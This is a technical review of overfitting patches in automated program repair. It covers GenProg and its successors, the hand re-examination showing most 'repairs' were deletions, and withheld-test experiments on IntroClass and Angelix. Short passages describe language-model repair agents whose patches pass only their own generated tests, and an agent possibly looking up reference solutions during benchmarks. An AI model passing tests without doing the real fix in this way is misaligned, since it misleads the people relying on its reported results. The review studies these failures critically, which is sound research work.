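# Overfitting Patches in Automated Program Repair, from GenProg to Language-Model Agents

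## How test-based program repair works and what an overfitting patch is

Automated program repair uses tools to fix faults in programs without a programmer writing the fix. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a criterion of correctness and returns a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. In most research the criterion is a test suite, in which each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected output. Most software projects already have tests, and a tool that relies on them does not need a formal description of what the program should do. GenProg, which dates from 2009, made this approach widely known, and the language-model agents that now edit whole code repositories still depend on it. They also still face the long-standing problem that a patch can pass every test and be wrong.

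### The repair loop

The tool starts with at least one failing test, which exposes the fault, and usually many passing tests. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes the passing tests as a specification of the expected behaviour and the failing tests as a specification of the bug.

The tool starts with fault localisation. It runs all the tests, records which statements each one executes, and ranks statements as most suspicious if they run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. It then generates candidate edits at the suspicious statements. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) uses "fault space" for the set of places a tool may change and "fix space" for the set of changes it may make there. Even a modest program has a great many combinations of the two.

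Validation follows. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Program Repair*, reduce this part to a loop of a few lines, roughly:

```
for each candidate in the search space:
    apply it and run the tests
    if every test passes: stop and return it
```

Genetic tools also need to rank failures, because they breed new candidates from the better old ones. Gao and colleagues give the usual score for a patched program p:

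fitness(p) = W_p × (originally passing tests that p passes) + W_n × (originally failing tests that p passes)

The tool's designer sets the weights W_p and W_n. The search ends when a candidate passes every test or time runs out. The tests are the search's only information about what the program should do, and a tool that stops at the first passing patch doesn't check whether a later candidate would be better.

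Generations of repair tools differ mainly in how they produce candidate patches. GenProg deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the same program, then mutates and recombines the results. RSRepair makes similar edits in random order. PAR fills in templates drawn from human fixes, such as a check that an object is not null. Prophet learns from past human patches which candidates look right and tries those first. SemFix, Angelix and Nopol use the tests to derive a logical constraint on the faulty expression, then use a solver to build an expression that satisfies it. Neural models trained on pairs of faulty and fixed code write the replacement directly. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separates systems built on large language models by whether they rely on extra training, a well-made prompt, a workflow the designer fixed in advance, or the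 model's own choice of the next step. Only systems of the last kind count as agents. An agent such as SWE-agent searches the repository, edits files, runs code and decides when it has finished.

Agents usually start with a written bug report, called an issue, but no failing test, so many systems write one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these generated tests from the repository's existing regression tests, which check old behaviour, and from the hidden tests that developers wrote alongside their own fix. SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues from real Python projects, reserves the hidden tests for grading.

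Withheld tests, in the strict sense, are those whose content and results play no part in producing or choosing the patch. Hiding a test's code is not enough, because if the system learns that a candidate failed and tries again, the test's result has influenced the patch. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, therefore count such a test as visible to the search.

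### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A *plausible patch* passes every test used to accept it. The term comes from *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015). A *correct patch* is a plausible patch that also makes the software behave as intended on inputs the tests do not cover. An *overfitting patch* is a plausible patch that is not correct. Smith and colleagues took the word "overfitting" from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but fail on held-out data. In program repair, the tests that guide the repair correspond to the training data.

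A very small program is enough to show all three. This function should return the absolute value of a whole number, but its author forgot about negative numbers:

```
def absolute(x):
    return x
```

The function `absolute` has two tests. The first checks that `absolute(5)` returns 5, and it passes. The second checks that `absolute(-3)` returns 3, and it fails because the function returns -3. The table lists four patches, each a single line inserted before `return x`, with their results on the two tested inputs and on two untested inputs.

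| Inserted line | 5 (tested) | -3 (tested) | -7 (untested) | 2 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none: the faulty program | 5 | -3 | -7 | 2 |
| `if x == -3: return 3` | 5 | 3 | -7 | 2 |
| `if x < 4: return -x` | 5 | 3 | 7 | -2 |
| `if x < 4: return 3` | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `if x < 0: return -x` | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

All four patches are plausible, and a tool with only the two tests has no basis for choosing among them. Only `if x < 0: return -x` is correct. The patch `if x == -3: return 3` is an example of *special-casing* because it checks for the tested input and returns the expected answer.

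Two measures follow from these definitions. The *overfitting share* is the number of overfitting patches divided by the number of plausible patches. The *correct yield* is the number of bugs for which a tool delivers a correct patch. Both can rise together. Suppose one tool returns one plausible patch for each of 10 bugs, and 5 are correct, while a stronger tool returns one for each of 40 bugs, and 10 are correct. The correct yield doubles from 5 to 10, and the overfitting share rises from 50% to 75%. A share of patches can also differ a good deal from a share of bugs or benchmark tasks, because a tool may return thirty plausible patches for one bug and a single patch for another.

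### Incomplete fixes and regressions

Yu and colleagues divide a program's possible inputs into those it already handles correctly and those that expose the fault. For `absolute`, the negative numbers expose the fault. A patch can overfit in two ways. An *incomplete fix* corrects the program's behavior on only some of the inputs that expose the fault. For example, `if x == -3: return 3` corrects it only for -3. A *regression* breaks the program on inputs it used to handle correctly. The patch `if x < 4: return -x` corrects the result for every negative number but breaks it for 1, 2 and 3. The patch `if x < 4: return 3` overfits in both ways.

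Special-casing is easy to miss when the constant looks like ordinary code. Gao and colleagues discuss a function that copies n characters from one buffer to another and returns the number copied. It runs past the end of a buffer when n is too large. The expected return value is 3 in all three of their tests, so a tool can pass them by adding the condition `index < 3` to the copying loop. The patched function still overruns a two-character buffer, and it now copies only three characters when four would fit, a case the original handled correctly.

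*Functionality deletion* is a cruder way to pass the tests, in which the patch removes or disables code.

```
def total(prices, code):
    t = sum(prices)
    if code is not None:
        t = t - DISCOUNTS[code]
    return t
```

The failing test calls `total([20], "EXPIRED")` and expects 20, but the function crashes because the table of discounts has no such code. The passing test calls `total([20, 5], None)` and expects 25. Deleting the `if` block makes both tests pass and stops the crash for every unknown code, but it also removes the discount for every valid code. A correct patch would change the condition to `if code in DISCOUNTS`. Qi and colleagues count a patch as deletion if it removes a line or block, or if it inserts a single `return` or `exit` statement, because that disables the code after it.

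A patch can also meet acceptance criteria other than tests without fixing the fault. Some repair tools work from the warnings of a static analyser, a program that looks for faults without running the code. Gao and colleagues point out that if the warning concerns memory that the program never frees, deleting the line that allocates the memory will remove the warning.

### Why finite tests leave a gap

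*Automatic Programming* (2024) describes a collection of inputs and expected outputs as an incomplete specification of what a program should do. For any finite test suite, one can write a patch that passes every test by storing each tested input with its expected output, while leaving the program's behavior on all other inputs unchanged. Adding a test doesn't rule out such a patch, because the patch can store one more entry.

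Wu and colleagues observe that adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged, provided the candidates are fixed and the executions are deterministic. In the example above, a third test requiring `absolute(-7)` to return 7 removes two of the three wrong patches, but `if x < 4: return -x` still passes. The size of the gap in practice depends partly on which edits a tool can make. GenProg cannot create a condition such as `x == -3` unless the program already contains it somewhere, but it can always delete a statement.

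Test suites this thin are often good enough for human programmers. Someone fixing `absolute` knows what an absolute value is and uses the tests to catch slips. No programmer would fix the checkout crash by removing discounts, so nobody had thought to test for that. Qi and colleagues argue that a suite suitable for human developers may be unsuitable for a patch generator that knows much less about the program.

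The more candidates a tool tries, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes the tests. Suppose the *false acceptance rate*, the probability that a wrong candidate passes, is one in a thousand. A developer who tries three wrong fixes will almost never get one past the tests, but if a tool tries 10,000 wrong candidates, about ten will pass on average. Language models restore some of the missing context, because they read the issue and have learned from a great deal of human code, but they also make it easy to sample many candidates. Which effect is larger has to be measured.

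### The test oracle problem

If there are too few tests, a natural remedy is to generate more automatically. Generating inputs is easy, but determining the correct output for each is hard. Whatever determines the correct output is called the *test oracle*. It may be an assertion in an existing test, a formal contract, another version of the program or a human judge.

Many test generators run the current program and record what it does, which causes problems when the program is faulty. Yu and colleagues give the example of an `add` function that wrongly subtracts whenever its first number is 10. A generator that runs `add(10, 8)` gets 2 and writes a test requiring that result. Any patch that passes this test preserves the fault. Such tests can guard against regressions because the old behaviour they record was right, but they offer little help with incomplete fixes, which leave faulty behaviour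 in place.

Researchers who assess patches after a tool has produced them have a better oracle in the *reference patch*, the fix that the software's developers wrote for the same bug. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, generate tests from the developers' repaired program and label a patch overfitting if it behaves differently on any of them. This is a form of *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs to find where their behaviour differs. A tool repairing a live fault cannot use this method because no reference patch exists yet. A patch that behaves differently from the reference may also be correct, because the developers' fix contains incidental choices and a different patch may meet the requirement equally well.

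A case from Django, a Python web framework, shows these difficulties occurring together in an agent's loop. According to the issue, Django's admin pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double quotes. Ahmed and colleagues report that the generated test checked one small value, and that the system revised its code until that value was displayed correctly. The revised code displays the placeholder for an empty field when JSON cannot represent the data. The developers' hidden test requires the data itself, in Python's notation, so the patch fails. The sentences that Ahmed and colleagues quote from the issue do not mention such data, and someone reading only those sentences could defend either behaviour.

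### Overfitting to tests and contamination

The word "overfitting", borrowed from machine learning, can mislead because a patch can overfit to tests without any training. Ahmed and colleagues use language models without further training, and the patches, rather than the models, turn out too narrow. *Contamination* is a different problem, in which the model's training data already included material from the benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for test examples that enter training, so that a score reflects recall. It distinguishes this from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer tunes a model towards a benchmark without training on the test examples themselves. *SWE Atlas* (2026) considers another possibility, that an agent looks up the reference solution online while it works.

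A model that reproduces a memorized reference patch has usually produced a correct patch, which will pass withheld tests and does not overfit. Contamination instead inflates the estimate of how well the model would repair bugs that were not in its training data. Wu and colleagues note that contamination and weak tests can occur separately, since a new task can have weak tests and a task with a strong test suite can have its solution in the training data. Using new tasks therefore addresses contamination but does not strengthen weak tests. The two problems overlap when the leaked material includes the hidden tests, because the model can then produce patches that special-case tests the evaluators believe were withheld.

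## The hand re-examination of patches reported by GenProg and its successors

Early evaluations of repair tools counted a bug as fixed once a patch passed the tests. Researchers later studied how the patches arose and how easily people could maintain them, but in 2015 Qi and colleagues could find no systematic check of whether the patches were correct. They carried out that check for GenProg and two tools built on it, RSRepair and AE, which was possible only because those patches were public. They also asked repeatedly for the patches of PAR, a template-based tool, but never obtained them.

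### GenProg's search and the reported results

GenProg stores a candidate patch as a list of edits, each of which deletes, inserts or replaces one statement of a C program. It only copies existing statements, on the theory that a large program already contains the code needed to repair it.

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe GenProg's search in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012). The search begins with 40 patches, each containing one random edit. GenProg is ten times as likely to edit a statement that only failing tests execute as one that passing tests also execute. It copies a statement only to places where the variables it uses are in scope, so most candidates compile. The fitness score gives the originally failing tests twice the weight of the others. To save time, GenProg scores candidates on all the originally failing tests but only a random tenth of the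 others, and runs the whole suite only on candidates with the top score.

GenProg uses high-scoring patches as parents. It joins the edit lists of two parents, drops each edit with probability one half, and mutates the result to form the next generation. An unsuccessful search ends after ten generations or twelve hours.

Le Goues and colleagues ran ten such searches in parallel on each of 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, the image library libtiff and the compression tool gzip. Together, the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. They reported that GenProg found patches for 55 of the 105 bugs, at an average computing cost of $7.32 per success.

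One of those patches concerned dates in Python, where six tests failed over whether the year "70" should mean 1970 or 70. The developers had removed a lookup table, 17 lines of special handling that used it, and a flag. GenProg removed the 17 lines but left an empty table and an unused flag as harmless clutter. Le Goues and colleagues described this patch and one other, and wrote that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches by hand. They left a study of patch quality to future work and said that developers would have to inspect and validate GenProg's patches.

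Qi, Mao and colleagues (a different Qi), in *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (2014), tested RSRepair, the random-order tool, on 24 of the 55 bugs. They reported patches for all 24, and RSRepair needed fewer trials than GenProg on 23 of them. AE tests single edits in a fixed order and tries to skip those equivalent to edits it has already tested. Its developers reported patches for 54 of the 105 bugs.

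### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard first checked whether the patches passed the tests, which the design of these tools should have guaranteed. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the test suite and compared its output with the correct output. For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches for each bug. The table gives their counts.

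| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Bugs reported fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For 37 of the 55 bugs that GenProg reported patching, no patch produced the right outputs on the tests used to validate it. The same was true of 14 of 24 bugs for RSRepair and 27 of 54 for AE. The tools accepted these patches because of faults in the test harness, the scripts that run the tests and report the results to the repair tool. Since the patches never fitted the tests, they don't count as overfitting.

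All 304 of GenProg's implausible patches came from two programs, libtiff and PHP. In libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, with 0 conventionally meaning success. A patched image tool could write a garbled picture, or none, and still pass if it returned 0. Qi and colleagues call such a check a "weak proxy". They believed that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, which were perhaps adequate for catching crashes when people were trying to make the program work. Of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches, 137 passed this way without producing correct output.

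The PHP error arose partly because the script that runs PHP's tests is itself written in PHP. The GenProg harness ran this script with the patched interpreter, so a patch could break the script that was supposed to test it. The harness then discarded the lower eight bits of the result, where the operating system records a crash, and accepted the patch if the remaining bits were zero. If a patch damaged the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script, the harness therefore counted the crash as a pass. It also accepted patches that made the script exit with code 0 after a test had failed. GenProg's results contained 196 patches for 28 PHP bugs, but only 29 of those patches, for 5 bugs, passed when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly.

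RSRepair used the same infrastructure, and only 5 of its 75 examined libtiff patches were plausible. In an earlier comparison made for the PAR tool, a version of GenProg found plausible patches for 16 of 119 Java bugs (13%), compared with 52% in the 2012 evaluation. Qi and colleagues suggest weak proxies as one explanation for the gap, though the different language and bugs could also explain some of it.

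### What the plausible patches did

Qi and colleagues then read each plausible patch in the context of its program and judged whether it removed the fault. For each patch they judged wrong, they produced a test that exposed it, writing a new one if the existing suite had none. They also checked their verdicts against the developers' fixes. Every patch they had judged correct behaved the same as the developers' fix, and the developers' version passed each new test.

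The re-examination found that 105 of GenProg's 110 patches overfit (95%), as did 40 of RSRepair's 44 (91%) and 24 of AE's 27 (89%). GenProg had a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 bugs for which it had any plausible patch. The original 2009 version of GenProg had reported patches for 11 bugs, and Qi and colleagues found the patches for 9 of those bugs wrong. The two bugs it fixed correctly were in demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines.

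Most of the plausible patches simply deleted functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, though some copied and moved several statements. Typically, the failing test was the only one that exercised some feature, so deleting the code it reached stopped the failure without making any other test fail.

A bug in libtiff shows how much damage this can do. The faulty code was a check against integer overflow, which happens when a calculation gives a number too large for the computer to store and the stored value wraps round to a much smaller one. In simplified form, with invented names, such a check looks like this:

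```
if (too_large(width, height))
    return ERROR;
buffer = allocate(width * height);
```

libtiff has a check for images whose dimensions overflow when multiplied. Without it, the program can reserve too small a buffer for an attacker's image and write past the end. The check was badly coded and fired when it should not have, so a test failed. The generated patches deleted the check, and every test passed because none contained an input that the check should have rejected. Deleting the check also reintroduced CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. In the BASIC compiler fbc, the patches likewise removed an overcautious check that had been preventing a buffer overflow.

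Other deletions removed ordinary functions that users would soon have missed. In gzip, the failing test exposed one mishandled case, but no test covered normal use of the same code, and the patched program could not decompress non-zero files. One PHP patch left the interpreter unable to set elements of an associative array to integer values.

Some deletions were milder. Patches for PHP and the network analyser Wireshark stopped memory errors by removing the code that frees memory, so the programs slowly leak memory instead of failing at once. Qi and colleagues remark that human developers sometimes use the same workaround. The web server lighttpd had shut down whenever its configuration file contained an unknown setting. The patches removed that check, so the server could start with such a file but still didn't support the setting.

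Deleting code can be the correct fix, as the Python date patch shows. All five of GenProg's correct patches, and all four of RSRepair's, each amounted to a single deletion. They were correct because they addressed two bugs that the developers had also fixed by deleting code.

### Kali, a tool that only deletes

If deletion explained nearly all the plausible patches, a tool that did nothing else should perform about as well. Qi and colleagues built such a tool, called Kali. It can force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, insert a `return` in a function, or remove a statement. It ranks statements by suspicion, takes the top 500, and tries all the `if` changes, then the returns, then the removals. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per bug, while the earlier tools' search spaces appear to contain tens of thousands. Kali usually found a patch within tens of minutes.

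On the 105 bugs, with the harness errors corrected, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3. GenProg had found 18 and 2, and AE 27 and 3. Kali also searched the whole application, while users of the earlier tools had to name the source file to repair. The benchmark makes that easy because, according to *ManyBugs/README* (Le Goues, 2014), its programs come cut down to the modules that contain the bug.

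Kali serves as a control in this comparison. It cannot copy code, combine edits or build on a partial success, so any advantage from those abilities should have appeared as bugs that the other tools fixed and Kali did not. There was exactly one such bug, a PHP bug that AE patched correctly and that no single deletion could repair. Kali correctly patched a different PHP bug that AE had patched wrongly or not at all. Each tool correctly patched only two or three bugs, which is too few to rank the tools by correctness. But Kali, which can only remove code, scored as high on the count of plausible patches as the best of the other tools, so that count is a poor measure of a tool's ability to repair bugs.

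### Stronger tests and no patches

GenProg's wrong patches might have been due to poor tests, so Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead it to better patches. They repaired the PHP harness, made the libtiff scripts compare the output image or its metadata with the correct result, and added the tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches. They then repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, using the same random seed.

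The new runs produced 13 patches for two bugs, one in libtiff and one in lighttpd, and all 13 were wrong. When Qi and colleagues wrote another test for each bug and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. The added tests eliminated the wrong patches, which lowered the overfitting share, but the correct yield stayed at two bugs.

One explanation is that GenProg's search space, limited to statements already in the program, held no correct patches for these bugs. The search space of SPR, a later tool with a wider range of edits, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those 20. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 human commits in six open-source programs, which found that only 3 to 17% of the commits could have been assembled from lines already in the program.

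They also suggest that the genetic search was too weak to find correct patches even where they existed. A genetic search needs partial successes to build on, but most of the benchmark's bugs have a single failing test. The original program already passes all the others, so a candidate has almost no room to be measurably closer to a repair. The search then behaves more like a random one, which fits the finding that RSRepair, which searches randomly, performed well against GenProg.

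The re-run could not separate the two explanations, but the search space looks like the tighter limit, because even a perfect search would have found correct patches for only a handful of the bugs that SPR gives any information about. A richer set of edits would allow correct patches for more bugs, but it would also admit more wrong candidates.

### The benchmark and the replies

Qi and colleagues concluded from the commit logs that 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the program did. Le Goues and colleagues had collected the 105 by searching version histories for places where a program began to pass a test it had failed before. A bug fix produces that pattern, but so does a new feature that arrives with its own test. In the 36 cases, passing the "failing test" requires behaviour the program never had, and GenProg can only try to produce it by rearranging existing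 code.

The benchmark later grew into ManyBugs, a set of 185 bugs in nine C programs. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues describe it in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015) and label only 12 of the bugs as feature additions, such as new notation for octal numbers in the fbc compiler. Since the 185 include the original 105, the two groups must have used different criteria to distinguish fixes from features.

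The ManyBugs paper concedes that tests are "at best partial and imperfect measures" of correctness. For example, a test that searches a program's output for a known bad string will pass if the program prints nothing. The paper reports checking that no test in ManyBugs would accept a program that crashed on launch. It also reports that the tests executed 80% of the statements in the faulty modules for PHP, but 34% for gzip and 25% for libtiff. It thanks Martin Rinard, who co-wrote the critical analysis, for identifying and correcting several problems in the benchmark.

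Le Goues and colleagues did not adopt all the corrections, however. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the ManyBugs harness no longer counted a crash of PHP's test script as a pass, but it still ran the script with the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code. The ManyBugs paper's baseline results list 17 of 24 libtiff bugs as repaired by GenProg, the same number as in 2012. Le Goues and colleagues present these baselines for comparing tools and say they have not examined the results in detail.

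The benchmark's creators left the original developers' tests mostly unchanged because they did not know each project well enough to capture its developers' intentions perfectly, according to the download page, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. On that page they describe libtiff's suite as particularly weak, thank Qi and colleagues, and direct users to that group's alternative harnesses, which they say add checks based on the group's "intuitions and insights" about what the programs should do. In 2017 GenProg's authors also published a note on the benchmark, with results from other harnesses.

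A benchmark that keeps the developers' tests shows what a repair tool would face in practice, and a tool used on libtiff would have met its exit-code checks. If the benchmark's creators improve the tests, it measures correctness better but depends more on their judgement. Keeping the weak tests is defensible as a way to run the tools, but it is much harder to defend counting the patches that pass them as repairs, as the figure of 55 out of 105 did. Other researchers repeated that figure as a count of repaired bugs, and GenProg's project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, gives it without qualification.

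Weak tests do limit the quality of patches, and Qi and colleagues expected deletion to succeed less often where tests covered more of the faulty feature. But their re-run suggests that the tests were only part of the problem, because GenProg produced no better patches when the tests improved. Qi and colleagues also somewhat softened their explanation of the implausible patches, attributing them to "experimental error" in the February 2015 version of their analysis and to errors in the infrastructure for evaluating patches in the May 2015 version.

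Wrong patches may still be useful as hints. Of the 24 bugs for which Kali's patch was plausible but not correct, the patch changed the same line as the developers' fix in 13 and the same function in 5. In another 5 it changed a different function with some connection to the fix, and in one it gave no useful information. Qi and colleagues argue that such a patch could show a developer where the fault is and what it affects, and that a plain deletion is easier to read than a complicated patch made of copied statements. Le Goues and colleagues had made a similar point in 2012, citing evidence that even incorrect patches can shorten the time developers take to deal with a bug. Kali's figures measure only how close the patches came to the developers' edits. Qi and colleagues did not observe developers using the patches, and a developer who mistook a wrong patch for a fix would be worse off.

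### What judgement by hand can show

Qi and colleagues published a test for every patch they rejected, so anyone can run the patched program and see the wrong output. Two of them, Long and Rinard, had a conflict of interest because they had developed SPR and Prophet, which compete with GenProg and appear favourably in the same paper. The published tests make that conflict largely irrelevant to the rejections.

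A verdict of "correct" is less certain, because testing a finite set of inputs can't establish it. Someone has to understand the code well enough to conclude that no input will make it fail. A mistake is unlikely here, since only 12 patches were judged correct, each matched the behaviour of the developers' fix, and most were simple deletions. Even if all 12 verdicts were wrong, the overall finding would become slightly stronger.

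Qi and colleagues acknowledge that judging a patch can be difficult in general, or not even well defined, but maintain that the right behaviour was clear for all the bugs they considered. Other cases have been less clear. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (Durieux, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) examined patches by GenProg, Kali and Nopol for Java bugs. Qi and colleagues report that this analysis found 8 of 42 plausible patches "undoubtedly correct", wording that allows for others whose correctness was uncertain.

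People reviewing patches also have to be asked whether the patches are correct. In an earlier study by Fry, Landau and Weimer, participants carried out maintenance tasks on code patched by GenProg. They worked as accurately as with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the study indicates whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong. A patch that wrongly removes a feature may well make the code easier to maintain.

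Checking patches by hand is also slow. The three tools produced 181 plausible patches in the sample, and for each one someone had to understand an unfamiliar C program and, usually, construct an input that broke the patch. The same team could not keep up with a tool that returns thousands of patches. The result also doesn't give an overfitting share for automated repair in general, because the benchmark covers only eight C programs, some with very thin test suites, and the three tools share the same few edits. It is a fair test of the claims made by GenProg's developers, since they chose the benchmark themselves and intended it to be representative.

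## Experiments that judge patches by withheld tests or formal contracts

When a faulty program has two independent test suites, researchers can check patches for overfitting more quickly than by hand. They give one suite to the repair tool and withhold the other, and any patch that passes the first but fails the second has overfitted. Researchers have run this experiment on genetic tools, tools that calculate a patch from constraints, and language models. Some have replaced the second suite with a formal contract, which states what the program must do on every input.

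### Student programs with two test suites

Large software projects rarely have even one thorough test suite, so Smith and colleagues used student homework instead. Their benchmark, IntroClass, contains 998 faulty versions of six programs that students wrote in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. The assignments are simple, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long.

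The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements, dividing the possible inputs into kinds and choosing a test for each kind. Smith and colleagues made the other suite with KLEE, a tool that finds inputs that reach a program's branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand where it missed a branch. Both suites are small, with 6 to 10 tests per program.

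They ran GenProg and RSRepair (under its original name, TrpAutoRepair) on the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. Each tool received a random quarter, half or three-quarters of those tests, or all of them, with the ratio of passing to failing tests held constant. Each tool attempted the resulting 3,112 scenarios 20 times each with different random seeds, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. GenProg patched 60% of the programs at least once, and RSRepair patched 57%.

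The median GenProg patch passed 75.0% of the withheld KLEE tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. AE, which makes only one patch per program, had a median of 50.0%. These percentages are shares of tests passed, not shares of patches that overfitted. But since the median patch failed some withheld tests, at least half of the patches overfitted. With suites this small, a patch that passes 75% may have failed only two tests, and the percentages are a poor measure of how badly it would misbehave in use.

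Tools given more of the instructor's tests produced patches that passed more of the KLEE tests. The trend was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but Smith and colleagues caution that none of the relationships they found was strong.

The effect of a patch also depended on the quality of the program before repair. When RSRepair patched a program that already passed most of its tests, it tended to break more of the withheld tests than it fixed. This case matters most in practice, because software in use usually passes nearly all its tests. Smith and colleagues draw the same conclusion for GenProg, but their data support it less well. GenProg broke more withheld tests than it fixed in programs that passed fewer than 75% of the guiding tests, and above that it broke about as many as it fixed.

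The largest effect came from who wrote the guiding tests. Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, so that the KLEE tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests judged it, and the patches generalised much less well. One student's median function shows why. It worked except when the third number was the median and the first was the largest, in which case it never reached a `return` statement. Guided by the KLEE tests, GenProg produced a patch containing these lines:

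```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first. Its input is 2, 0, 1, and the median is the third number, so the patch passes all six. The patched function returns 8 for the input 6, 2, 8 and returns 2 for the input 8, 6, 2. The student's faulty version correctly returned 6 for both. KLEE had found inputs that reach every branch of one correct program, and these may not expose the mistakes in a different program.

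With another random seed and the same tests, GenProg instead added a final `return n3`. This patch is correct for every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable apart from the student's equality checks, which they take to be wrong, but if two of three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Changing only the seed gave a correct patch instead of one that made the program worse.

The students overfitted too. The course's grading system showed them how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, but not the tests themselves, and they could resubmit until the deadline. Many of their final submissions failed some of the KLEE tests, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between the students' results and the tools'. This does not establish that the tools match novices, because the students' results varied widely and the suites were small.

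Smith and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was GenProg's usual step of removing unnecessary edits from a patch, on the theory that a small change is less likely to special-case the tests. Turning this step off made no detectable difference to overfitting. The second combined three or more patches for the same bug into one program that returned the most common answer. This gave a negligible improvement for RSRepair when the KLEE tests guided the repair, and none otherwise. Voting can correct errors only if the patches fail on different inputs, and these patches were too similar.

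### Patches calculated from constraints

GenProg guesses an edit and then tests it. SemFix and Angelix first work out what value a suspicious expression should have had in each test, then build an expression that produces those values. Because the values come from the tests, the resulting patches can overfit too.

Suppose a program prints the result of `x - y`, and a failing test has x = 1, y = 2 and an expected output of 1. Angelix replaces the suspicious expression with an unknown, α, and runs the program normally until it reaches α. From there it uses symbolic execution, which keeps α as a symbol and records what the program does with it. If a later branch depends on α, Angelix records the condition for taking each route, called the path condition (PC). A solver then looks for values of α that satisfy

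PC ∧ (actual output = expected output)

In this example, α must be 1. The solver then synthesizes an expression from variables, operators and constants that equals 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` work. Angelix requires a patch to satisfy the test constraints and favors patches that resemble the original code, so it would choose `y - x`, which keeps the minus sign. However, the solver guarantees the patch only for the tested values. When x is 3 and y is 10, the two expressions give 7 and 3, and the test can't determine which is right.

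Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, measured how often patches from semantics-based tools overfit. They ran Angelix with its own synthesiser and with two alternatives, CVC4 and Enumerative, and also ran its predecessor, SemFix. They took 225 programs from IntroClass that failed at least one of the instructor's tests, and about 650 bugs from Codeflaws, a collection of faulty entries to the Codeforces programming contests. The Codeflaws bugs they chose were in comparisons and logical conditions, which suit these tools. The tools repaired these bugs using the tests available to contestants, and the researchers then checked the patches against the contest committee's tests.

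The table gives the number of patches that failed a withheld test, out of all the patches that passed the guiding tests. Each tool returned at most one patch per program.

| | IntroClass | Codeflaws |
|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 61 of 81 (75%) | 44 of 81 (54%) |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 57 of 71 (80%) | 76 of 91 (84%) |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 48 of 59 (81%) | 80 of 92 (87%) |
| SemFix | 86 of 99 (87%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

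On IntroClass, SemFix patched more programs than Angelix, but only 13 of its patches passed the withheld tests, compared with 20 of Angelix's. Neither SemFix nor the two alternative synthesisers try to stay close to the original expression, which Le and colleagues suggest is one reason the alternatives did worse. Staying close to the original makes sense if the programmer was nearly right, but in one median program the alternatives found the correct condition and Angelix did not.

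Le and colleagues also varied the number of guiding tests and concluded that it mattered less in their experiments than Smith and colleagues had found for GenProg and RSRepair. The IntroClass results support this for three of the four configurations, whose overfitting shares barely changed. For Angelix, the share calculated from the counts fell from 84% with a quarter of the tests to 81% with half, 79% with three-quarters and 75% with all of them. On Codeflaws, it fell from 88% with a quarter of the tests to 54% with all of them. These comparisons are rough because the results for partial suites combine five random samples.

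As the partial suites grew on IntroClass, the number of wrong Angelix patches fell from 72 to 60 to 52, while the number that passed the withheld tests stayed at 14. Re-running GenProg with stronger tests likewise eliminated wrong patches without producing more right ones. Le and colleagues infer that constraint-based tools may be safer than GenProg's kind when there are few tests. But one of the two studies measured the share of tests that a patch passes, and the other measured the share of patches that fail any test, so their results are not directly comparable. Angelix was also hardly safe, since about 80% of its patches were wrong whatever the size of the suite.

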